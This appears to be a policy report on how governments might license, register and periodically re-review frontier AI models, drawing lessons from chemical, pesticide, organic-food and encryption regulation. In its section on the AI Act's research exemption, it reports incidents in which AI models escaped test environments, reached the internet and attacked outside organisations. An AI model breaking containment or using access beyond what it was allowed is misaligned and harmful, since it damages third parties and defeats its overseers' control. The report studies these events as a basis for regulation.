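On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to mean that the administration had not singled Anthropic out. In a statement quoted by RANE (2026), OpenAI opposed making such government vetting permanent. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

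Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so they are unlikely to treat a request as optional. The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

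Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The order invoked no such statute. But the Commerce Department could use export controls to take the models off the market without a licensing law. I think "licensing" fairly describes the effect on the largest developers, as long as it isn't taken to mean a settled procedure with published criteria and a right of appeal.

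The government finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either term, and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the government more likely to test what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Companies and customers cannot look up which models need clearance or which have it.

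### The bills before Congress

By early December members of Congress had made three proposals for a more regular system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Approval before release | Who tests the models | Other main features |
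|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Required for advanced models | Independent verification organisations | A full licensing regime |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No general requirement | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | No general licence, but models must meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for unintended actions that harm others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

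The MONITOR Act depends most on how the law defines a model, because the definition determines what an approval covers. If approval were tied to a version number, the developer in the earlier example could add internet access without asking for a new approval. The SAFE AI Act is less exposed to this problem because an evaluator who works inside the company can hear about a new tool or more training while the company is still planning it, and can ask for a test whether or not the model's name changes.

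Independent verifiers would need an approved list of their own, because somebody has to decide who may do the verifying. An earlier bipartisan draft in the House would have had the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license them, and developers would have faced penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A list of verifiers should go out of date more slowly than a list of models, since an organisation's competence doesn't change every six months. But if developers chose and paid the verifiers themselves, the list would do nothing about the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat.

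The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin, which is three generations of models if each lasts six months. The outline, published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), is meant to lead to a law that adapts as the technology changes.

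Another bill would not require models to be approved. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Good models would not have to wait for approval, and the shutdown power would apply however much a model had changed. But officials would use the power only after they had noticed a danger, and it would be of little use once thousands of people had downloaded a model's weights.

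### The case for a registry and the case against

The events of June are a good argument for a registry. The government stepped in without one, using a law meant for exports, on grounds it did not fully disclose. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based" (quoted by PYMNTS from Politico). With a public registry, developers would know what to submit, customers would know what officials had tested, and a company that was refused could ask a court to compare its treatment with its rivals'. Regulators would also know which models were on sale, whereas FDA does not know about many of the GRAS ingredients on the market. If testers found a flaw in one model, officials could see which products used that model.

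The number of frontier developers is also manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five, and suggests that at this scale government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors. But it also warns that a requirement to get clearance before release would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without them, officials would either delay new models or let them through without proper assessment, and those models would still carry an official approval.

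Opponents worry more about government power than about delay. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin with safety and extend to what models are allowed to say. The voluntary framework that the government finished in August is secret, so it would not reassure them. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers and open-source developers also feared that closed models would become entrenched as "government-approved". Large companies have not always objected to licensing. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, though newer laws have favoured published safety frameworks instead.

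The objections about power apply mainly to a registry that grants permission, and much less to one that only keeps records, because a developer doesn't need anyone's consent to file an entry. A registry that only keeps records could also handle change more easily. The developer would file a fingerprint of the weights, a list of the model's tools and safeguards, and its test results, then send an update whenever any of these changed significantly. Officials could require permits only for the few models with alarming test results, and specify in each permit the weights it covers, its conditions, and how long it lasts.

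Officials would still have to judge which changes are significant, and a developer could describe an important change as routine. But officials would have a dated record to compare with what the model does. In the earlier example, the developer would have notified them in June that the model was about to gain internet access, and they could have tested its browsing before the developer turned it on for everyone.

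## Outside the rule: substitutes, exemptions and unreleased models

A registry of released models would not include a model that only the developer's own staff use, however dangerous it was. This is a scope gap, in which a product creates the risk a rule is meant to control but does not meet the rule's definition.

Suppose a campsite bans charcoal barbecues because of the fire risk. A camper who lights one breaks the rule. If the campsite instead allowed "safe" barbecues, campers could certify their own, as US food companies do with GRAS ingredients. A camper who brings a wood-burning stove neither breaks the rule nor self-certifies. The stove may throw more sparks than charcoal would, but the ban doesn't cover it, so the warden can't object to it even if he enforces the rule perfectly.

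### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastic and the linings of food cans, and for years they also coated till receipts with it. A BPA molecule consists of two ring-shaped phenol groups joined by a short bridge. These groups make BPA useful because they react easily to form long chains, but they also resemble part of the hormone oestradiol, so BPA can attach to the body's oestrogen receptors. The EU banned BPA in baby bottles in 2011 and, from January 2020, limited it to less than 0.02 percent of receipt paper by weight.

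Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which have the same two phenol groups as BPA but a different bridge between them. The European Chemicals Agency found that the amount of BPS receipt paper on the EU market more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, just before the limit took effect. The switch was legal because the limit covered only BPA.

*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of the two substitutes and compared how strongly they acted like oestrogen in laboratory tests. *Exposure to Bisphenol A, Bisphenol F, and Bisphenol S in U.S. Adults and Children* (Lehmler and colleagues, 2018) measured all three chemicals in urine samples from a national survey in 2013 and 2014.

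| | BPA | BPS | BPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average oestrogenic potency, with BPA as 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Range across tests | – | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 4.83 |
| Share of urine samples containing it | 95.7% | 89.4% | 66.5% |
| Median in adults, micrograms per litre | 1.24 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On these averages, replacing BPA with the same amount of BPS would cut oestrogenic activity by about two-thirds, while replacing it with BPF would not reduce it at all. If we multiply each chemical's median urine level by its potency, the two substitutes together add about 40 percent to the activity of the BPA. This estimate is rough because urine levels do not show how much of a chemical reaches the body's tissues, tests on cells do not show harm to people, and some BPF forms naturally in mustard. Americans' BPA levels had also roughly halved over the previous decade, so the switch may have reduced total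 activity. But shoppers who bought "BPA-free" products to avoid hormonal activity often got less of a reduction than the label implied.

### One substance at a time, or a whole class

Rules that name a single substance encourage this kind of replacement. A manufacturer that has to give up BPA wants a substitute that works in the same machines and products, and the closest one is usually a chemical relative. In this case, the feature that makes the substitute work also gives it hormonal activity. The regulator then has to make a new case against the substitute, which may have been studied much less. The EU adopted its BPA limit for receipts in December 2016, but its classification of BPS as toxic to reproduction did not apply until late 2023.

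Regulating chemicals by class would remove the incentive to replace a banned chemical with a close relative. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency reported on a group of 148 bisphenols and related chemicals, and recommended restricting more than 30. But chemicals in the same class can differ in their effects. In *Evidence of Absence* (2017), Soto and colleagues found no oestrogenic activity in tetramethyl bisphenol F, which a coatings company had chosen for a new can lining. A ban on all bisphenols would have ruled it out and discouraged companies from looking for safer versions. A class ban can also push companies towards an unrelated chemical with different faults. When the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 19 alternatives to BPA in receipt paper, it found none clearly safer.

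The EU's Regulation 2024/3190, adopted in December 2024, combines the two approaches for materials that touch food. It bans BPA in most of them, starting in July 2026 for most new products. It also defines bisphenols by their structure and bars any that the EU has officially classified as causing cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm or hormone disruption, unless the Commission authorises a particular use. Once officials classify another bisphenol, the bar covers it without a new food law. This approach spares bisphenols that nobody has shown to be harmful, but a harmful one stays outside the bar until officials classify it. BPF had no such classification when the Commission adopted the regulation, although it acts similarly to BPA in laboratory tests.

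### Models used only inside the company

An AI developer can create a scope gap without changing its product, by not releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an early 2026 estimate by METR that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Companies use these models to write code and to help build their successors. An internal model can pose a similar risk to a released one, since it can also break into other computers or be stolen. Nothing suggests, however, that companies keep models in-house to escape regulation, as a manufacturer might choose BPS to escape a limit on BPA.

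The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market. That seems to leave internal models out, but Pistillo sets out an argument for including them:

1. A developer that wants its staff to get much use out of a model builds it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and other programs.
2. The developer puts that system into service when staff begin to use it. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union".
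3. Recital 97 of the Act says that a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market.
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply.

The second step depends on where people use the system. If only staff in California use it, and nobody in the EU uses what it produces, the Act may not apply. Recital 97 also exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This would probably exempt a model that sorts the company's post but not one that writes much of the code for its commercial products, though a developer could dispute the second case. Pistillo treats the question as open.

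### Openly released models from abroad

The AI Act applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market. If a developer in another country publishes a model's weights but clearly excludes the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the provider instead. Regulators can then hold that company responsible, but it may have only ten people and be unable to easily evaluate a model it did not train. If someone downloads the weights and runs them privately, there may be no provider that regulators can reach.

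### The dispute over the research exemption

The 2026 dispute over the AI Act began with accidents during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

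Soon after its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 providers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

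The companies' best defence is the text of the Act. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before release is not subject to the Act.

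The Commission gave a different impression in September, when it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to apply the Act to a model's development and testing only if the model is later released. Suppose a developer trains a model in March, the model breaks into another company during a test in May, and the developer releases it in July. The Act covers the model because it reached the market, so the Commission could ask whether the developer had managed the risks properly in May. If the developer had instead scrapped the model in June, the Act might never have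 applied to it. The legal status of the accident would depend on a decision the developer made afterwards. The developer would also have an extra reason not to release the model, even if it kept using the model internally.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which is another possible way around the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data. An agent that leaves a simulation when nobody meant it to does not fit that definition well.

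A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and used only for scientific research. To interpret it, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault could meet a similar test. A powerful agent that can reach the internet is much harder to describe as under controlled conditions. But the AI Act contains no such test, and a court might refuse to borrow one from chemicals law.

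The Commission seems to have a stronger case over models that companies released than over those they kept internal. According to Soares, the Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an accident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. So it evidently thinks the Act covers at least some accidents during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was also reportable but that future incidents may not be.

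Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers will be of little use, because it can't withdraw a model from the market if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He suggested holding companies to the safety commitments they made under the code of practice, and perhaps restricting models' internet access until the problems were fixed. A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover could still deter carelessness.

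Victims may not be able to rely on lawsuits instead. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and a member of the European Parliament discusses the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Under the EU's existing product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, which is roughly what happened here.

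Exempting research is reasonable, because a university group that trains 50 small models and throws away 49 should not have to file paperwork on each. But the exemption lasts until release, as if the danger began only then, and an agent that attacks real companies during a test has already caused harm.

### Four ways to close a gap

The campsite could adopt any of four rules that have equivalents in AI law. It could ban anything that throws sparks, ban all solid fuel, make every large group tell the warden what it plans to burn, or let the warden forbid any other dangerous item.

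| The law covers | Example | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| An effect | Any model able to break into well-protected systems | A developer can't be sure of its duties until it has tested the model, and experts may disagree about the result |
| A class | Any model above a compute threshold, released or not, and all models derived from it | The core is clear, but developers will argue about what counts as derived |
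| A developer | Every model that a large frontier developer trains or uses | The company knows its own status early, but may not know how much to do for each minor model |
| Whatever officials designate | Any other model that they judge to be as dangerous | No developer can be sure that it is outside the law |

A rule that defines models by their effects would cover both an internal model and an efficient one that falls below a compute threshold. A rule that covers a whole class of models is easier to apply but will include harmless ones, just as a ban on all bisphenols would include harmless chemicals.

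The AI Act already lets the Commission designate models below its compute threshold. But this power covers only general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those excludes models used for research before release. The Commission can therefore designate a small but capable model on the market, but probably not a research model that is never released. The Commission also needs staff to find models to designate. In July the AI Office's safety team had 38 people (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

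California's 2025 law places its duties on developers. Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, whether or not those models have reached the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that Illinois legislation also names development as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties in these states still begin at deployment.

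For unreleased models, duties on the developer seem the best of the four. Few companies can train a frontier model, those companies know they can, and only they can see what their internal models are doing. A large training run could trigger the duties, which would exempt most university research. This would still miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, so the law would also need to let officials designate such a company. To limit the uncertainty this creates, the law could require officials to give written reasons and allow the company perhaps 60 days to comply, except in emergencies.

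## Sunset clauses: approvals that end unless renewed

The power to designate dangerous models lets officials bring new ones under a rule, but it doesn't affect approvals they gave years ago. A sunset clause ends a listing, a limit or a whole law on a set date unless someone renews it. OSHA's workplace limits stayed in force for decades mainly because nobody had to do anything to keep them, which makes sunset clauses attractive.

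Whether a sunset clause protects anyone depends on its default, meaning what happens on the expiry date if nobody acts. Suppose a town council lets a café put tables on the pavement until the end of the year. If the council forgets to renew the permission, the café has to take the tables in, which leaves pedestrians more room. But if the council had banned pavement tables until the end of the year and forgotten to renew the ban, every café could put tables out on 1 January, and pedestrians would have less room.

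The effect of letting a numerical limit expire is harder to predict. If a limit of ten tables per café expires, there may be no limit at all, or an older limit of four may return, so the clause has to specify which.

| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| A listing | The product loses its permission | People it might harm, and companies that sell rival products |
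| A number | The fallback in the clause applies | Depends on the fallback |
| A whole law | The duties end | The companies that had to obey it |

### Why the default matters

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, describes temporary laws as statutes with a clause that ends their legal authority on a set date, and finds that they make up a significant part of what Congress passes. According to *After the sunset*, a temporary law differs from a permanent one in that it ends by default. The default matters because, although a legislature can repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one at any time, passing any law is difficult. This gives an advantage to whoever is content for nothing to happen.

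For example, passing a US law normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each is equally likely to support or oppose an existing law, independently of the others. If the law is permanent, it has a seven in eight chance of surviving, because all three must agree to repeal it. That chance falls to one in eight if the law is temporary, because all three must agree to renew it.

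The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás favours temporary rules for fast-changing technology because permanent ones can easily become obsolete. *The Innovation State* (Ranchordás, 2015) proposes sunset clauses, "sunrise clauses" that delay the start of a rule, and experimental regulations. In an experiment, a government might try a rule in one region for three years, measure the results and then decide whether to keep it. But Ranchordás makes this case for situations where regulators are unsure which rule is best, not where they are unsure whether the public is safe. Many AI rules exist because of doubts about safety, so the argument covers only some of them.

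There is little systematic evidence on whether sunsets work. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted that empirical studies were scarce although the theoretical literature was growing. The pesticide, organic food and encryption programmes are useful cases because all three had expiry dates but differed in what happened by default, in practice, when those dates arrived.

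### Pesticide approvals in the EU

The EU approves the active substances in pesticides, the ingredients that kill the pest, for a limited term. A first approval lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15. The manufacturer has to apply for renewal, and officials re-examine the evidence. If the review isn't finished in time for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, the European Commission can postpone the expiry date.

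The Commission has used this power often. The approval of glyphosate, the weedkiller, was due to expire on 31 December 2015, according to the EU General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025). In October 2015 the Commission extended it, in a regulation that covered a long list of other substances too. A press release from the Court of Justice of the EU and a report by the news service Agence Europe, *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*, give the number of extensions that three substances had reached:

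| Substance | Use | Extension | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimoxystrobin | Fungicide | Sixth | November 2021 |
| Boscalid | Fungicide | Fifth | May 2022 |
| Glyphosate | Weedkiller | Fourth | December 2022 |

Extensions were usually short, but they added up. The December 2022 extension for glyphosate lasted one year. Agence Europe's *Génération Futures challenges extension of authorisation of five highly toxic pesticides* (2024) reported that by January 2024 chlortoluron and tebuconazole had received another "exceptional" year while officials continued reviews that had already taken eight years. The campaign group PAN Europe puts the longest delays at up to 10 years in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*.

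The Commission also extended approvals in bulk. The May 2022 regulation that extended boscalid's approval, described in *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025), covered well over a dozen substances, from acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) to aluminium phosphide, a highly poisonous fumigant. It is hard to believe they all needed the same treatment.

Suppose a regulator has 450 approvals that each last 15 years, so 30 come up for renewal every year. If it can finish only 20 reviews a year, the backlog grows by ten a year, and after a decade 100 products are on sale under extensions. Farmers depend on many of them, and the manufacturers did nothing wrong, so letting all 100 expire would seem unreasonable. Each extension looks sensible on its own, and the regulator never has to address its shortage of reviewers.

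How much harm a delay does depends on the outcome of the review. In 2023, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for another ten years. That same year it refused to renew dimoxystrobin, after extending its approval at least six times. During those extensions, farmers could use a substance that officials found did not qualify for approval when they finished the review.

On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission in cases that three environmental groups had brought over these substances. It held that an extension is provisional and exceptional, so the Commission could not grant one automatically whenever a review was late. According to the German website SAGST, the Commission must check in each case how long the assessment actually took and whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for example by sending inadequate data. Manufacturers therefore have less to gain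 from delaying a review, because they should no longer get extensions for delays they cause, but the ruling does not give the authorities more reviewers.

PAN Europe complains that the Commission kept proposing extensions for numerous substances after the ruling. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making many approvals unlimited. This would let reviewers concentrate on the substances that worry them most, instead of reviewing substances on a fixed schedule. But the manufacturers of the other substances would no longer have to make the case for keeping them on sale.

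European pesticide approvals expired unless they were renewed or extended. The Commission could postpone the expiry date far more easily than it could finish a review, so products usually stayed on the market when reviews were delayed.

### The US list for organic food

In the United States, the National List names the synthetic substances that organic farmers and food companies may use, and the natural ones they may not. Under the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, an entry is valid only if the National Organic Standards Board has reviewed it within the past five years and the Secretary of Agriculture has renewed it. The Board's 15 members include farmers, food processors, scientists and consumer advocates, and its decisive votes need a two-thirds majority.

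The Board used to vote on whether to keep each substance, so ten of the 15 members had to support it. In September 2013 the US Department of Agriculture announced that the Board would vote on whether to remove a substance instead. Congress had not changed the expiry clause, and ten votes still settled the matter, but they now had to be votes against the substance. If all 15 members vote, the change has this effect on the Board's recommendation:

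| Members who want to keep the substance | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Keep | Keep |
| 6 to 9 | Let it expire | Keep |
| 5 or fewer | Let it expire | Remove |

Six members could end a listing before the change, but now six can keep one even if the other nine want to remove it.

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Peter DeFazio, the main sponsors of the 1990 Act, objected that the new procedure conflicted with the law they had written. But one could reasonably argue that a minority should not be able to remove a substance that a large majority had accepted onto the list and that farmers had planned around. In 2018 Congress sided with that view by requiring a two-thirds majority for any Board vote to amend the list.

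Even ten votes may not be enough to remove a substance. In November 2016 the Board recommended removing carrageenan, a thickener made from seaweed, but the department renewed it in 2018. The five-year reviews still make the Board look at old entries, but the expiry date no longer puts much pressure on anyone who wants to keep a substance.

### Certificates for encryption

US federal agencies have to protect sensitive data with encryption that the government has validated. Validation applies to the cryptographic module, the hardware or software in a product that does the encrypting. An independent laboratory tests the module, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

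The government approved a new standard, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled every remaining certificate under the old standard to leave the active list in September 2026, so companies had more than seven years' notice.

By early 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, FIPS 140-3, according to the consultancy Corsec in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In May 2024, Corsec measured a government wait of 728 days under the new standard and 393 under the old. NIST kept the deadline but offered interim validations, which lasted two years instead of five, for modules submitted before 2024. It said these greatly sped up its work. By October 2025, a typical basic validation took about a year, with only two to four months of that spent on testing, according to Lawlor (2025).

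The old certificates moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026, as Ivezic (2026) reported that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*. The queue for the new standard had shrunk by about a third during the summer. The first two totals below come from sec-certs' archives of the official list, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and the last comes from NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026).

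| Date in 2026 | Modules in the queue |
|---|---|
| 28 June | 295 |
| 10 September | 198 |
| 30 November | 181 |

These totals leave out modules still at the laboratories. There were 234 of those in July, according to FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use. Some companies also waited far longer than the typical year. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an encryption library in the Ubuntu operating system goes back to September 2023. The library was still in the queue on 30 November 2026, though its maker may have resubmitted it since.

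The deadline held partly because it was mild. Agencies may keep using a module on the historical list in existing systems, but they may not put it into new ones. If every old module had become illegal at the deadline, agencies would have had to shut down working systems or ignore the rule, and NIST would have been under much more pressure to give way. The drawback is that old modules can stay in use for years, as grandfathered power plants did.

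FedRAMP told cloud providers caught between the standards that they could switch to a module with a new certificate, stay on the old module, or move early to one still awaiting approval. They had to record either of the last two as an open vulnerability. The old module was no weaker on 22 September than the day before, so recording it as a vulnerability reflected its certification status more than any new danger.

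The expiry date also did little to bring in newer methods. Future quantum computers may break today's encryption, and some of the new modules use "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand them. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main post-quantum methods. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both in April 2025, but its certificate came about 19 months later, in November 2026. By then ordinary web browsers were already using post-quantum encryption.

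### An AI clearance that expires

For AI models, expiry is simplest when it applies to a permission. Suppose a regulator approves a model for two years in March 2027. Unless the approval is renewed, the developer must stop selling the model in March 2029, which benefits rivals and people the model might have harmed. To renew, the developer has to apply and supply new test results, so it can't profit from keeping quiet about an old model's faults.

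Developers may not mind letting a clearance expire, because the model will probably be several generations old by then and retesting it may cost more than it earns. Many old models would then leave the market without dispute, and officials could spend their time on the few that developers still wanted to sell. The clearance would also have to specify which changes to the model it covers, as any registry entry must.

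The businesses that lose are those that built products on the old model. A hospital that spent a year testing its appointment system with that model may not want to start again. If hundreds of customers feel the same way, they will ask for an extension, as European farmers might for a pesticide, and the regulator will find it hard to refuse. The regulator could copy the encryption programme by barring new customers on the expiry date and letting existing ones continue. But it should set a final date for existing customers too, perhaps a year later, or the exemption could last as long as the product.

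Expiry has much less effect on open models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The law could still forbid companies from selling services based on an expired model.

### A compute threshold that expires

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has no expiry date, so it stays the same if the Commission does nothing. If legislators set it to expire on 1 January 2028, what applies afterwards would matter more than the date.

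Without a fallback, no amount of training compute would automatically make a model count as a systemic risk. The Commission would have to designate dangerous models one at a time. The largest developers would gain most from any delay, so they would have good reason to dispute every proposed replacement. A dispute that lasted past the deadline would end their extra duties until the Commission designated their models.

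Suppose instead that the threshold fell to 10^24 FLOP unless the Commission replaced it. More developers would then face the extra duties, so they would want the Commission to set a new number in time. Developers also know the most about how much compute a given ability now requires, and the fallback would give them a reason to share that information. Contract lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule made deliberately unwelcome to whoever is best placed to replace it. It would also offset the one-sided commercial pressure for a higher number.

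The Commission might miss the deadline anyway. Dozens of harmless models would then come under the full rules, and small companies would have to comply with them only because the Commission was late. A milder fallback would require developers of models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP only to report those models and run a short set of tests.

### An AI law that expires

When a whole safety law expires, the companies it regulates gain from inaction, because they only have to keep its supporters from assembling a majority again rather than persuade a majority that the law was a mistake.

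Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The legislature originally set the act to end in May 2025, but that year it postponed the repeal to July 2027, when the duties will lapse unless legislators act again. So far the clause has made legislators return to the law after only a year, which is what supporters of sunsets want. But the law was modest and had little organised opposition, so its renewal is weak evidence of whether a stricter one would survive.

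A stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would make developers of the most advanced AI systems take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is long enough to learn from the tests, but the default favours developers, because the requirement lapses if Congress does nothing. If the tests prevented disasters, Congress might see no urgent reason to renew the programme.

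The proposed federal ban on state AI regulation had the opposite default. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. If the ban had become law, states would have regained their powers in 2035 unless Congress acted, which would have helped supporters of state regulation. Until then, congressional inaction would have helped developers, because without a federal law there would have been few rules on AI at either level.

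*After the sunset* finds that temporary legislation can affect behaviour beyond its end date, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A developer that has hired a testing team and built its release schedule around the tests might keep testing after the requirement expires. Counting on this would be unwise for the most expensive safeguards, since a developer would save the most by dropping them.

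### Cliffs and lobbying

Critics of sunset clauses object that an expiry date causes a large change overnight and gives lobbyists a regular opportunity to exert influence. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that temporary laws lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. Kysar doubts that such laws tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

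The US tax credit for business research shows the problem. Congress introduced it in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it repeatedly, sometimes after it had lapsed, and made it permanent only in 2015. Until then, companies couldn't be sure the credit would still exist when they finished their research, and they had to keep lobbying for it. Legislators had little reason to make it permanent while companies kept lobbying them and were grateful for each extension.

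AI developers could respond to an approaching expiry date in similar ways. If a testing law were due to end on 31 December, a developer might delay a December release until January, or stop hiring testers a year before the law was due to end in case it lapsed. Officials would also lose experienced colleagues who didn't want to wait to learn whether their jobs would continue.

Better design can answer part of this objection. Legislators can stagger expiry dates so that reviews do not all fall due at once, and let existing users continue for a limited time. They can allow one fixed extension, and refuse it to a company that caused the delay, as the General Court's ruling implies. They also have to pay for enough reviewers, since otherwise any strict deadline will either remove good products or be relaxed.

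Lobbying is harder to prevent through the design of a sunset clause. But companies also lobby over permanent laws, and an expiry date at least gives people with less influence a known occasion to be heard. This defense of sunset clauses is convincing for permissions, because the company that wants the renewal has to provide the evidence, and the public is protected if it fails to. The defense is much weaker for safety laws, because the public has to win the same argument every few years, and the law expires if companies win once.

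Legislators who worry that a safety law will become outdated can put an expiry date on its technical details instead of its duties. In a law like the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the duty to test could be permanent, while the definition of an advanced system could expire every two years. If officials had not replaced the definition by then, a broader one would take effect.

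## Rolling review: keeping entries in force while they are re-examined

Under rolling review, officials re-examine entries or limits on a schedule, and each stays in force in the meantime. Similarly, a doctor checks a repeat prescription once a year while the patient keeps taking the tablets. An expiry date, by contrast, can remove a product before anyone has examined the evidence about it.

Either a calendar date or new evidence can trigger a review. If a patient reports dizzy spells in March, the doctor doesn't wait for the annual check in December. The annual check is still useful because it can catch problems nobody has reported, such as a tablet the patient no longer needs.

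Under rolling review, a product stays on the approved list while it is re-examined, so the company that makes it loses nothing when the review is late. Rolling review therefore protects the public only if officials can keep up with the schedule.

### The number of reviews a schedule requires

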